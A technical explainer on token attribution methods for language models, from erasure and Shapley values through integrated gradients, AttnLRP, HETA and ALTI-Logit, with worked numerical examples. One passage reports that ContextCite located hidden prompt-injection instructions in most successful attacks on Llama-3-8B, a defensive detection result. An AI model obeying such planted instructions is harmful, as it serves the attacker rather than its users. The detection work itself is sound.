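In the first case, erasure gives both inputs a score of zero, although the output would drop to zero if both were erased. In the second, it gives each input a score of 1, so the scores add up to 2 for an output of 1.

"A" and "report" could be an example of the first case, since both signal a singular subject. An analyst can test this by removing both at once. If the joint effect is larger than the sum of the two separate effects, the tokens are redundant. If it is smaller, they probably depend on each other. Checking every pair in a prompt of 2,000 tokens would take almost two million runs, so the analyst needs some idea of which pairs to test. Li and colleagues avoided fixed pairs by training a search procedure to find the smallest set of words whose removal changes a classifier's decision.

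They also found that in classifiers built on GloVe word vectors, one of the 50 dimensions dominated almost every task. When they removed it and retrained the classifiers, a different dimension became dominant, and removing both didn't reduce accuracy. The first dimension's high erasure score was correct for the original classifiers, but its information was redundant because other dimensions also carried it. Erasure measures what a trained model uses, and the input may contain much more usable information.

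### Shapley values

Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the output among the tokens. A token's value is the change in the output when that token is added, averaged over every order in which the tokens could be added to an empty input.

If either input alone is enough to make the output 1 and a arrives first, the output rises from 0 to 1 and stays there when b arrives, so a gets a credit of 1 and b gets 0. If b arrives first, the credits are reversed. Averaged over the two orders, each input gets a credit of one half.

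Now suppose both inputs are needed. Adding the first input changes nothing, and adding the second raises the output from 0 to 1. Each input comes second in one of the two orders, so the average contribution of each is again one half.

For n tokens, the Shapley value of token i is:

sum over all sets S of other tokens: [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [output(S and i) − output(S)]

Here |S| is the number of tokens in S, and the first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the tokens in S come before token i. Ordinary erasure uses only the term of this sum in which all other tokens are present.

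*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) shows that Shapley values are the only additive feature attribution scores with three properties. First, the scores add up to the difference between the output for the full input and the output for an empty one. Second, tokens that are absent from the input get a score of zero. Third, if the model changes so that a token contributes at least as much as before to every combination of other tokens, its score does not fall.

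These properties make Shapley values a fair division of credit. But in both examples each token gets one half, so an analyst can't tell from the values whether either token would have been enough or whether the model needed both. Plain erasure separates the two cases, because it scores each token 0 in one and 1 in the other.

Exact Shapley values require the output for every subset of tokens. That means 32 runs for 5 tokens and more than a million for 20. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, estimates them from a sample of subsets. It runs the model on each sampled subset and fits a linear regression that predicts the output from which tokens are present. The coefficients are the scores. Each subset of k tokens gets this weight in the regression:

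weight = (n − 1) ÷ [number of subsets of size k × k × (n − k)]

With 10 tokens, a subset that keeps just one has a weight of 0.1, while a subset that keeps five has a weight of about 0.0014. Nearly empty and nearly full inputs get the most weight because they show most clearly what a single token does. The full and empty inputs get infinite weight, which forces the scores to sum to the difference between the model's outputs for those two inputs. With these weights and all subsets included, the regression gives the exact Shapley values.

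KernelSHAP still needs a way to remove tokens. Lundberg and Lee define the output for a subset of tokens as the model's average output given those tokens, which resembles input marginalization. To compute this average, they suggest treating the features as independent, but words in a sentence usually depend on each other.

### Regression on random deletions

ContextCite also fits a regression to random deletions, but it relies on the fact that most of a long context is usually irrelevant to a given statement. It works as follows:

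1. Split the context into sentences.
2. Delete each sentence with a probability of one half, and repeat this to get, for example, 32 shortened contexts.
3. For each one, compute the probability p of the original statement and convert it to log(p ÷ (1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit and so suits a linear regression better.
4. Fit a linear regression with LASSO, a technique that penalizes large coefficients and sets many of them to exactly zero.
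5. Use the remaining coefficients as scores.

In a summarization task, 95% of the statements that Llama-3-8B wrote depended on at most 11 sentences of the article. In a question-answering task, the number was 6, although some of the articles had hundreds of sentences. A statement counted as depending on a sentence if deleting that sentence changed the statement's probability by a factor of at least two. When so few sentences matter, the number of runs needed grows only slowly with the length of the context. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

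With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat attention weights, gradients and deletion of one sentence at a time on three benchmarks. Articles in one benchmark averaged 166 sentences, so deleting each sentence in turn took about five times as many runs. ContextCite also found more influential sentences than KernelSHAP, especially with few runs.

Another test used documents in which an attacker had hidden instructions to manipulate the model's answer. In 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B, the sentence with the hidden instruction got the highest score. In two much smaller sets of attacks on Phi-3-mini, the rates were 85% and 90%.

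Redundant sentences are a weak point. Suppose that k sentences contain the same fact and that the output is 1 if at least one of them remains and 0 otherwise. A sentence then makes a difference only when all the other copies are missing, so with random deletion its expected coefficient is:

(1/2) to the power of (k − 1)

Two copies each get a coefficient of one half, the same as their Shapley values. Five copies each get one sixteenth, compared with a Shapley value of one fifth, and LASSO may reduce such small coefficients to zero. All five are missing in one out of 32 runs on average, so a small sample may not include such a run. *ContextCite* recommends setting aside a few deletions and checking whether the regression predicts their effects.

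On a set of reading questions, the method also predicted the effects of random deletions less accurately at word level than at sentence level. This is probably because an answer depends on more words than sentences, and because words affect each other's meaning more strongly than sentences do.

### Predicting deletions from attention

Even 32 extra runs for each answer may be too many for a system that answers questions all day. ContextCite's successor, AT2 (Attribution with Attention), moves the cost to a single training phase. This is the method, mentioned earlier, in which Cohen-Wang and colleagues learned a coefficient for each attention head. The training blocks attention to random sets of tokens, 32 times on each of 2,000 texts. The score of a sentence in a new text is then:

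score = sum over all heads of (head's coefficient × head's attention to the sentence)

For Llama-3.1-8B, computing these scores took less than half the time of one ordinary run of the model and about an eighth of the time of a backward pass. Since ContextCite needs at least 32 runs per text, the computation saved makes up for the training after about 2,000 texts. Coefficients learned from a general collection of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task at hand.

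Cohen-Wang and colleagues note two limits of AT2. Its score adds up separate contributions, so it can't represent interactions between tokens. A head's attention also relates to the whole predicted distribution. If the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, it probably attends to evidence for both. AT2 would give the same scores whichever word the model then produced, so it is unsuitable for comparing a target with a foil at the same position.

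### Searching from coarse to fine

*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) introduces MExGen, a method that reduces the number of model runs by first scoring large units such as sentences, then splitting only the highest-scoring ones into phrases or words and scoring again. In a document of 50 sentences with 20 words each, erasing each word in turn takes 1,000 runs. MExGen would need 50 runs for the sentences and, if it split the top three, at most 107 more for their 60 words and the other 47 sentences.

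MExGen and PartitionSHAP both group tokens to reduce the number of model runs. One test compared them by removing the highest-ranked tokens, up to a fifth of the text, and measuring how much the output changed. MExGen did better on seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. The largest gap was for Llama-3-8B on reading questions, where MExGen scored 54.9 to 57.0, depending on how it computed the attribution scores, and PartitionSHAP scored 38.5. The exception was Flan-UL2 on news summaries, where MExGen scored about 32 and PartitionSHAP scored 33.2.

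The lower end of that range, 54.9, came from plain erasure, which removed one unit at a time. More elaborate scoring, based on regression and Shapley values, added only about two points. Most of the advantage over PartitionSHAP therefore seems to come from choosing sensible units and refining the right ones. However, plain erasure can miss redundant evidence. If two sentences contain the same fact, both may score near zero in the first round, and MExGen will then never score their words individually.

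MExGen can also work with models that return only text, by replacing the probability with a measure of how similar the new answer is to the original. In one comparison, the resulting rankings had a correlation of at most 0.58 with those from log-probabilities, so the two measures are only partly interchangeable.

Prompting the model to rank the parts of the text by how much they mattered takes less compute. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tried this with DeepSeek-V3. On one set of news summaries, the model's ranking scored 10.5, while MExGen scored 12.3 to 12.7. On another, the model's ranking scored 13.5, level with plain erasure and slightly below the other two versions of MExGen.

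### Adding noise instead of removing the token

The methods above remove text, which can have side effects. *Noiser* (Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues, 2025) instead adds a little noise to the embeddings. For each token, it searches for the largest amount of random noise that leaves the model's top prediction unchanged. It then takes the smallest of these amounts, adds that much noise to each token in turn, and scores the token by how far the probability of the prediction falls. For example, if the top prediction stays the same up to a noise level of 0.2 on "report" and 0.9 on "the", each token in turn gets noise at 0.2, and "report" will probably get the higher score.

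Ghasemi Madani and colleagues tested Noiser on six models with 0.5 billion to 9 billion parameters. Their faithfulness measure randomly masks parts of each embedding in proportion to the token's score and compares the effect with that of masking by random scores. On short factual prompts such as "LeBron James professionally plays the sport of", Noiser averaged 1.81 and the best of nine other methods averaged 0.59. On biographies, which the models continued for ten tokens, Noiser averaged 5.58 and the runner-up, ordinary erasure, averaged 3.67. The differences are large, but the measure perturbs embeddings as Noiser does, which may favour Noiser.

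Ordinary erasure did better than Noiser in a test that doesn't involve embeddings. A larger model received only the top-ranked half of the words in each factual prompt and had to predict the missing answer. It was correct for 51% of the prompts with the words chosen by erasure and for 45% with those chosen by Noiser. This test is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness, since it measures whether a different model can infer the answer from the words.

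Noiser is also slower than ordinary erasure. Its search takes about ten runs per token, and producing the scores takes more. A little noise does not remove a word, so the model may still recognize "report" as a singular noun. In that case, the score measures how easily noise disturbs that reading rather than the effect of losing the word altogether.

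## Computing gradient-based attributions

Gradient methods estimate a token's contribution without removing the token. In GPT-2 Small, the gradient of a logit with respect to the embedding of "report" has 768 numbers, one for each number in the embedding. Each number in the gradient is a slope, so if the first is 0.5, raising the first number of the embedding by 0.01 raises the logit by about 0.005.

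The model computes the logit in a forward pass, and a backward pass then applies the chain rule from the logit back to the embeddings. With a foil, the analyst differentiates the difference between the two logits, which still takes only one backward pass. The methods below turn gradients into scores in different ways:

| Method | What a token's score measures | Sign | Passes through the model |
|---|---|---|---|
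| Gradient norm | Sensitivity to small changes in any direction | No | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Gradient × input | Estimated effect of setting the embedding to zero | Yes | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Integrated gradients | Share of the change in output between a baseline and the input | Yes | 1 forward and 1 backward per step, often 20 to 300 steps |
| AttnLRP | Share of the output, handed back layer by layer | Yes | 1 forward, 1 modified backward |
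| HETA | Mixture of curvature and the effect of masking | No | At least 1 forward per token, plus passes for the curvature |

### Gradient norm and gradient × input

The two simplest methods reduce a token's gradient to a single number with these formulas:

gradient norm = sum of the absolute values of the numbers in the gradient

gradient × input = sum of (each number in the gradient × the matching number in the embedding)

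The gradient norm is never negative, so it doesn't show whether a token counts for or against the target. Yin and Neubig left it out of their user study partly for this reason. The formula above is the L1 norm. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) also tries the sum of the squares of the gradient's components. With either version, a word's score is the sum of its tokens' scores.

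Gradient × input has a sign, and it can rank tokens quite differently. Here are three invented tokens with embeddings of only two numbers:

| Token | Embedding | Gradient | Gradient norm | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, −1) | (0.5, 1) | 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 | 2 × 0.5 + (−1) × 1 = 0 |
| B | (1, 1) | (0.3, 0.2) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | (3, 1) | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Token A ranks first by gradient norm but last by gradient × input. Raising both numbers in its embedding by 0.1 raises the logit by 0.15, more than the same change does for B or C. But shrinking the whole embedding by a tenth leaves the logit unchanged, because the change in the first number lowers it by 0.1 and the change in the second raises it by 0.1. Gradient norm measures how strongly the logit responds to changes in the embedding in general, while gradient × input measures how it responds to shrinking the embedding.

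Some researchers instead sum the absolute values of the products, as Abbasi, Modarres and Pilehvar (2025) did in *NormXLogit*. Token A would then score 2 and rank first again, and the scores would lose their signs. An analyst who reports "gradient × input" should therefore state which sum they used.

### The link to erasure

Shrinking an embedding all the way to zero is one of the ways to erase a token. If the output kept the same slope along the whole way, the total change would be the slope times the distance, added up over all the numbers in the embedding:

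output(full input) − output(embedding of token i set to zero) ≈ gradient × input for token i

This is a first-order estimate, meaning it uses the slope at the starting point and ignores any bend in the function. In general, it is exact only for a linear model, where an input x with weight w adds wx to the output, so erasing the input removes exactly wx.

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, derive the error for other models as half the curvature along the path to zero, multiplied by the square of the distance. For example, the function x² has a slope of 6 at x = 3, so gradient × input is 18, but setting x to zero lowers the output only from 9 to 0. The curvature is 2, so the error is ½ × 2 × 3² = 9. Because the error grows with the square of the distance, an estimate that works well for a tiny change in an embedding may be far off for erasing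 it.

In GPT-2, a token's word embedding and position embedding have the same gradient, so the analyst must choose whether to multiply that gradient by the word embedding alone or by the sum of the two. Using the word embedding alone estimates the effect of erasing the word while keeping its position.

Like erasure, gradient × input misses both inputs when they are redundant. The previous section had two examples with inputs a and b, both equal to 1. Either input is enough for the output a + b − ab, while the output ab needs both. The slope for a is 1 − b = 0 in the first case and b = 1 in the second, and the slope for b is the same. Gradient × input therefore gives each input 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, the same scores as erasure.

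### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed averaging gradients over a path instead of relying on the slope at one point. The path starts at a baseline, an input that stands for "no information", and runs in a straight line to the real input. All the embeddings move together, so at 30% of the way each one is 30% of the way from its baseline value to its real value. The score is:

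integrated gradient = (value in the input − value in the baseline) × average gradient along the path

Integrated gradients averages the gradient for each number in a token's embedding along a straight path from a baseline to the real input, then multiplies that average by the change in the number. The token's score is the sum of these products. For x² with a baseline of 0 and an input of 3, the gradient rises steadily from 0 to 6 and averages 3, so the score is 3 × 3 = 9, which equals the change in output. Averaging also helps when the output has leveled off at the real input and the gradient there is close to zero.

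With several tokens, the scores always add up to the total change:

sum of all scores = output(input) − output(baseline)

In the examples with a and b, integrated gradients give each input one half in both cases, because the slope averages one half along the path. These are also the Shapley values. The two methods can differ, as in an example from Sundararajan and colleagues where the output is the smaller of two inputs, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated gradients assign all the credit to the first input, because it is the smaller one along the whole path. Shapley values give each input one half, because the output stays at zero until both inputs have changed from the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the preference for either answer somewhat subjective.

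The sum also limits what the scores can explain. Suppose that "has" leads "have" by 3 logits in the Impressionists sentence and by 2 at the baseline. The scores then divide up only the difference of 1 logit. They leave out the model's preference for "has" without any information from the input, which may be most of the lead, so it helps to report the baseline output along with the scores.

### Choosing the baseline and the number of steps

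Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes on attribution, lists five possible baselines for language models: zero vectors, padding tokens, mask tokens, the average embedding and random text. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend zero vectors for text because training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings, which makes a zero vector the extreme case of an unimportant word. In a translation model, they set all embeddings to zero except those of the start and end markers.

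The baseline affects the scores through the first factor in the formula. If a token has the same embedding as the baseline at its position, its score is zero however much the model relies on it. With the average embedding as the baseline, tokens close to the average tend to get small scores. Arras and colleagues point out that ordinary use provides no known correct answer for tuning such choices. Trying two or three baselines at least shows whether the ranking depends on them.

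A computer can't average over infinitely many points, so it takes a fixed number of steps along the path. For x² between 0 and 3, evaluating the slope at the end of each step gives these results:

| Steps | Estimated score | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10.80 | 20% |
| 20 | 9.45 | 5% |
| 100 | 9.09 | 1% |

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the error within 5%, but they used 100 to 1,000 for the translation model because it was highly nonlinear. They recommend comparing the sum of the scores with the change in output and adding steps if the two differ. This check can't detect a poor baseline, because with enough steps the two match for any baseline.

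The steps are independent, so many can run in parallel. With 100 steps, integrated gradients takes about 100 times as much computation as gradient × input. On a prompt of 2,000 tokens, it still takes far fewer passes than erasing each token in turn.

### Points on the path that match no text

GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, whose embeddings are isolated points in a 768-dimensional space. The vector halfway between a zero baseline and the embedding of "report" doesn't correspond to any token. Using a padding token as the baseline puts a real token at each end of the path, but the points in between still don't correspond to tokens. The model never received such vectors in training, so its gradients there may reveal little about how it processes text. Integrated gradients nevertheless give these points the same weight as points close to the real input.

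The halfway point also doesn't represent a half-erased text. Llama 2, for example, adds no positional encoding to its embeddings and normalizes the size of every vector before the first attention block, so halving all the embeddings barely changes what this block receives. The halving has its effect later, when the block's nearly full-sized output is added to the halved embeddings in the residual stream.

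A variant named Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients (UDIG) follows a bent path closer to the embeddings of real words. According to Bau Lab, it works better than the straight path on sentiment and question-answering tasks. Scores along a bent path still add up to the change in output if the steps are small enough. But Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight path is the only single path that guarantees equal scores for two inputs that have the same values and play the same role.

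### Changing the backward pass

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) takes a single backward pass but replaces some of the chain rule's steps with rules of its own. It starts with the logit, or the lead over a foil, as an amount of credit to share out. Each layer divides the credit it receives among its inputs, and a token's score is the total that arrives at its embedding. In a linear layer, an input gets credit in proportion to what it added:

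credit of an input = (what the input added ÷ the layer's output) × credit of the output

If two inputs contribute 3 and 1 to an output of 4 with a credit of 8, the inputs get credits of 6 and 2. When a nonlinear function takes a single number, as in the MLP blocks, its input gets the same credit as its output.

Attention needs further rules because a head multiplies transformed vectors by attention weights, and both depend on the input. The weights come from a softmax over raw attention scores, and each raw score comes from multiplying a "query" vector for the reading position by a "key" vector for the position it reads. An earlier version of LRP treats the weights as constants and gives all the credit to the transformed vectors. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, divide it as follows:

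1. Give half of the credit to the attention weight and half to the transformed vector.
2. Pass the weight's half back through the softmax, using gradient × input for this step alone.
3. Split what arrives at each raw attention score equally between the query and the key.

"Report" can thus earn credit for drawing a head's attention as well as for the information the head takes from it.

For normalization, AttnLRP treats the divisor as a constant and passes the credit through unchanged. Ordinary gradient × input would lose almost all of the credit. Doubling every number in a vector does not change the normalized vector, so the effects of the individual numbers cancel when added up. Achtibat and colleagues put the loss at 99% with common settings.

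A smaller amount of credit still disappears in the softmax. Even when all raw attention scores are zero, the softmax produces equal positive weights, so part of its output doesn't come from any input. AttnLRP leaves that part unassigned, so its scores don't add up exactly to the logit. *Revisiting LRP* points out that earlier LRP methods for transformers also lose the credit that belongs to the position codes, because they ignore them.

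Arras and colleagues show that AttnLRP amounts to gradient × input on a slightly altered model. For each product ab, the program computes ½ab twice and marks one copy as a constant. The sum is still ab, but the gradient is halved, which splits the relevance equally between a and b. Their version ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the original software.

The method takes little compute, so it is practical for long prompts. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied it to agent tasks with prompts averaging over 12,000 tokens in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*. They used it to explain why Qwen3-4B preferred a wrong token to one that would have led it back to a correct response, and found the scores informative for some failures but not for all.

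The equal split has an odd consequence. Scores can depend on the order in which a program multiplies, even when the result is the same. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, demonstrate this with the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. The table adds the scores from the two gradient methods:

| Method | Score of 2 | Score of 3 | Score of 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
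| Erasure | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |
| Gradient × input | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| Equal split, computed as (2 × 3) × 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Equal split, computed as 2 × (3 × 4) | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |

You et al. found the same kind of difference in small attention networks without a softmax. An ordinary transformer applies a softmax between the two multiplications, so a programmer can't simply regroup them. Still, an AttnLRP score depends on how the model computes its output, while erasure and plain gradients depend only on the output.

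### Adding curvature

Second-order methods measure how the gradient changes as the embeddings change. The second derivatives form a table called the Hessian, with one entry for every pair of embedding numbers. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens in GPT-2 Small, the Hessian has about 590 billion entries, so these methods have to estimate the parts they use.

HETA, the method that Pramanik and colleagues propose, combines curvature with attention and masking:

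score = attention share × (0.5 × curvature + 0.5 × effect of masking)

HETA computes each token's attention share by tracing attention weights and vector sizes through the layers to the position of the prediction. The shares of all tokens add up to 1. The curvature term is the sum of the absolute values of second derivatives of the target's log-probability, which HETA estimates with random vectors. For the last term, HETA masks the token and uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the whole predicted distribution shifts.

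HETA is meant to catch tokens that have almost no gradient but would affect the prediction if their embeddings changed more than slightly. However, its formula has no gradient term, so in a linear model, where the curvature is zero, a token would get credit only through masking. The scores are also never negative, and the masking term covers all possible next tokens, so HETA as it stands can't show whether "report" favours "has" over "have".

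Pramanik and colleagues estimate only the second derivatives within a single token's embedding, although their theoretical appendix defines the second-derivative term over all pairs of tokens. In the examples a + b − ab and ab, the only nonzero second derivative is the mixed one between a and b, which is −1 in the first and +1 in the second. The single-token version therefore gives zero for both. The all-pairs version detects the interaction but drops its sign, so it cannot distinguish redundant inputs, as in a + b − ab, from inputs that only have an effect together, as in ab.

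HETA takes more time and memory than the gradient methods it builds on. To reduce both, Pramanik and colleagues process long texts in overlapping windows of 512 tokens, and for Llama-3.1-70B they compute the curvature only in the last six layers. They report better results than nine other methods, but one of their measures raises doubts. This measure is the share of credit on a relevant passage minus the share on an irrelevant one. It can't exceed 1 for scores that are never negative, but the reported values for HETA range from 4.25 to 5.10.

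## Computing ALTI-Logit

ALTI-Logit divides the logit that the model computed for the actual text. Ferrando and colleagues divide it first among positions and then, with ALTI, among input tokens.

### From the logit to positions

In the Impressionists sentence, the model predicts the verb from the vector at the last position, "Impressionists". As shown earlier, the logit splits into one part for each block if the divisor in the final normalization counts as a fixed number:

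logit of "has" = embedding · column + sum over layers of (attention output · column) + sum over layers of (MLP output · column)

Since only attention moves information between positions, the method splits the attention outputs further. Each head transforms a position's vector with two learned matrices, a value matrix and an output matrix. Adding up the heads gives one transformed vector for each position:

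transformed vector of position j = sum over heads of [attention weight on j × (normalized vector at j × value matrix × output matrix)]

The attention output is the sum of these vectors plus a learned bias that belongs to no position. The attention weights and the standard deviation by which normalization divides each vector depend nonlinearly on the input. The method fixes both at the values they had when the model ran, so the vectors and the bias still add up exactly to the output the model produced. But a token gets no credit for influencing the weights or the standard deviation.

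Each position's contribution to the logit in a given layer is then a dot product:

logit update from position j = transformed vector of position j · column for "has"

Suppose the transformed vector is (1, 2), the column for "has" is (0.5, 1) and the column for "have" is (1, 0). The position adds 2.5 to the logit of "has" and 1 to that of "have", so it raises "has" by 1.5 relative to "have". Subtracting the columns first gives the same answer, since (1, 2) · (−0.5, 1) = 1.5. An analyst comparing a token with a foil can therefore use the difference between their columns.

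The same calculation works for a single head. Ferrando and colleagues applied it to sentences like "After Lee and Evelyn went to the lake, Lee gave a grape to", where GPT-2 Small should predict "Evelyn". Earlier research that intervened on the model's internal computation had found that some heads in the last layers copy the right name into the prediction and others work against it. In the logit updates, some heads likewise used the right name to raise its logit, and others used it to lower it.

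In translation models, each decoder layer has a second attention block that reads the source text. An analyst can split its output in the same way to see which source word added to the logit of a translated word, and use the result to align the two texts.

Adding up a position's updates over all layers gives a simpler method, which Ferrando and colleagues call Logit. It does not account for mixing, so if a head picks up information about "report" from the position of "about", Logit assigns that contribution to "about".

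### How ALTI measures mixing

ALTI estimates how much of each input token a position holds. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2022) developed it for BERT and similar models. ALTI starts from the same transformed vectors but needs them for every position, not only the last. It also adds the residual connection to each position's own transformed vector, because it estimates what the whole vector contains after the attention block, including what was there before.

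The method compares each transformed vector with the block's output at that position, which here means the full sum including the residual connection. A transformed vector close to the output counts as a large contribution:

distance = sum of the absolute differences between the numbers in the output and those in the transformed vector

closeness = size of the output − distance, or zero if this is negative

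share = closeness ÷ sum of closeness over all positions

The size of the output is its L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its numbers, so the distance is called the L1 distance.

Take a text with two tokens. In the first layer, the output at position 2 is (4, 2), which is the sum of (3, 1) from token 2 and (1, 1) from token 1. The output has a size of 6.

| | Transformed vector | Distance to (4, 2) | Closeness | Share |
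|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 2 | (3, 1) | 1 + 1 = 2 | 6 − 2 = 4 | 2/3 |
| Token 1 | (1, 1) | 3 + 1 = 4 | 6 − 4 = 2 | 1/3 |

Kobayashi and colleagues had measured contributions by the length of the transformed vector, which ignores its direction. Suppose the output (4, 2) is the sum of (4, 2), (3, −3) and (−3, 3). The last two cancel, but all three have similar lengths, so each would get about a third of the credit. With ALTI, the last two are at distances 6 and 8 from the output, so their closeness is zero and the first vector gets all the credit.

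The reason for using L1 is that in many transformers, a few of the numbers in each vector are far larger than the rest. Euclidean distance squares the differences, so a difference ten times as large counts a hundred times as much, and those few numbers can dominate the result. In removal tests on BERT, measuring distance instead of length had a much larger effect than choosing L1 over Euclidean distance.

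In 2022, Ferrando and colleagues also applied ALTI to ten BERT models that differed only in their random starting weights. ALTI's token rankings agreed across the models more than gradient rankings did. Ferrando and colleagues take this as a sign of robustness, since the models made nearly the same predictions. But models can reach the same predictions in different ways, so some of the disagreement between gradient rankings could reflect real differences between the models.

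### Multiplying the layers

The shares in the first layer refer to tokens. In later layers they refer to positions, whose vectors are already mixtures. To get back to the tokens, ALTI uses a procedure called rollout. It puts each layer's shares in a matrix with one row for each receiving position and one column for each source, and multiplies the matrices:

token shares after layer 3 = matrix of layer 3 × matrix of layer 2 × matrix of layer 1

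In the two-token text, position 1 can't attend to position 2, so it holds only token 1 at every layer. After the first layer, position 2 holds one third of token 1 and two thirds of token 2. Suppose position 2 then draws half from position 1 and half from itself in the second layer. Its share of token 1 becomes ½ × 1 + ½ × ⅓ = ⅔, and its share of token 2 becomes ½ × ⅔ = ⅓.

Rollout, which is older than ALTI, originally multiplied raw attention weights and assumed that attention and the residual connection each supply half of every vector. Kobayashi and colleagues found that other positions contribute considerably less than half in masked language models, as in the 18.8% for BERT-base mentioned earlier. ALTI estimates this balance separately for each position and layer.

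ALTI by itself can't explain why a model preferred "has" to "have". Its shares describe what a vector contains, and they are the same whichever word the analyst asks about. They are also never negative. ALTI-Logit gets its target and its signs from the logit updates, and uses the shares only to divide each update among the tokens:

score of token s = sum over layers and positions of (logit update from the position × share of token s in the position as it enters the layer)

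The table applies this formula to the last position of the two-token text. The logit updates are invented.

| Layer | Update from position 1 | Update from position 2 | What position 2 holds | Token 1 gets | Token 2 gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Token 2 only | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | ⅓ token 1, ⅔ token 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | −3 | ⅔ token 1, ⅓ token 2 | 1 − 2 = −1 | −1 |
| Sum | 2 | 1 | | 1 | 2 |

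In the second layer, the positions add 1 and 3 logits, but ALTI-Logit gives each token 2 because it credits a third of position 2's contribution to token 1. Over all three layers, Logit ranks token 1 first with a score of 2, while ALTI-Logit ranks token 2 first. Both methods distribute the same total of 3 logits. Without mixing, each position would hold only its own token and the two methods would give the same scores.

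### Running it

The original program runs the model once to record the inputs and outputs of its layers. Custom code then computes the transformed vectors in a second pass. Neither pass uses gradients or changes the text, so the analyst doesn't have to choose a baseline or a replacement token.

Memory can be a problem on long prompts. For a prompt of 2,000 tokens, Logit needs transformed vectors only for the last position, or 2,000 per layer. ALTI needs one for every pair of a position and an earlier position, or about two million per layer. In OPT-125M, which is about the size of GPT-2 Small, each vector has 768 numbers. A layer therefore produces about 1.5 billion numbers, and a program has to process them in batches.

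The second pass also has to match the model's design. Ferrando and colleagues designed it for GPT-2, OPT and BLOOM. Arras and colleagues extended it to Llama models, in which several heads share the same keys and values and normalization only rescales. They did not adapt ALTI-Logit to BERT, which normalizes after each block instead of before it, because that would have required a substantial redesign.

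### What the scores leave out

ALTI-Logit scores add up to only the part of the logit that comes from the attention blocks at the last position. The MLP blocks and the position's own embedding also add to the logit, but the method doesn't assign their contributions to input tokens. Suppose "has" leads "have" by 3 logits, of which 1.8 come from attention, 1 from the MLPs and 0.2 from the embedding. The token scores then add up to 1.8. Reporting the MLP and embedding contributions next to the scores shows how much of the lead the scores leave unexplained.

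The MLPs can contribute to the decisions that the scores are meant to explain. Ferrando and colleagues found a hidden unit in the MLP blocks that favours singular verbs when the subject is singular, in two sets of sentences. Another favours singular nouns after "this" or "that", for example "movie" over "movies" after "William described this". If such a unit helps to choose "has" in the Impressionists sentence, it probably relies on information that came from "report", but ALTI-Logit gives "report" no credit for it. This gap affects only the last position. ALTI-Logit does count information that an MLP adds at an earlier position if a later attention head picks it up.

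ALTI-Logit also gives tokens no credit for changing where a head attends. In "After Lee and Evelyn went to the lake, Lee gave a grape to", the second "Lee" indicates that the grape must go to Evelyn. A model could use this by shifting a head's attention from "Lee" to "Evelyn". The head would then copy "Evelyn" into the prediction, and ALTI-Logit would credit "Evelyn". The second "Lee" could get a score near zero even if the model would have predicted "Lee" without it. Erasure would be more likely to detect its role.

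The shares are a rough summary of what each token contributes. Suppose a position's vector is (2, 2), with (2, 0) from token A and (0, 2) from token B. ALTI assigns half of the vector to each token. If a later head reads only the first number, everything it passes on comes from A, but B still gets half of the credit. If the head instead subtracts the second number from the first, A adds 2 and B takes away 2, so the update is zero. Both tokens then get a score of zero, even though each had a strong effect.

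Setting negative closeness to zero hides opposition within a layer too. If the output (4, 2) is the sum of (6, 3) and (−2, −1), the second vector shrank the output by a third, but its share is zero. The measure also penalizes vectors longer than the output. A vector that points in the same direction as the output but is twice as long gets a closeness of zero, although it clearly shaped the result.

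For these reasons, Ferrando and colleagues' advice to use ALTI-Logit for debugging and alongside other methods is worth following. Several other methods address at least one of the gaps.

### Including the MLP in the mixing

ALTI measures each layer's mixing right after the attention block, although the MLP that follows can strengthen what came from one token and suppress what came from another. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* proposes Value Zeroing, which measures the mixing after the MLP. To measure how much position 2 contributes to position 5 in a layer, Value Zeroing replaces the value vectors of position 2 with zeros in every head, recomputes the layer's output at position 5, and measures how much the direction of that output changes. The attention weights stay fixed. Deleting the token from the layer's input would also change the queries and keys, and therefore the attention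 weights, so the comparison would no longer describe the original computation.

Value Zeroing found that BERT uses the words that determine another word's grammatical form, in the same sentences where the corrected attention weights made those words look unimportant. Its scores for these words also tended to be higher in layers where a classifier could more easily tell singular from plural using the model's vectors (correlation 0.65). The correlation for ALTI's shares, taken layer by layer without rollout, was −0.01.

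With rollout, the two methods are closer. The paper compared their token scores with the drop in the probability of the right word when a token is blanked out:

| | Correlation for ALTI | Correlation for Value Zeroing |
|---|---|---|
| BERT as released | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| BERT trained further on the task | 0.19 | 0.31 |

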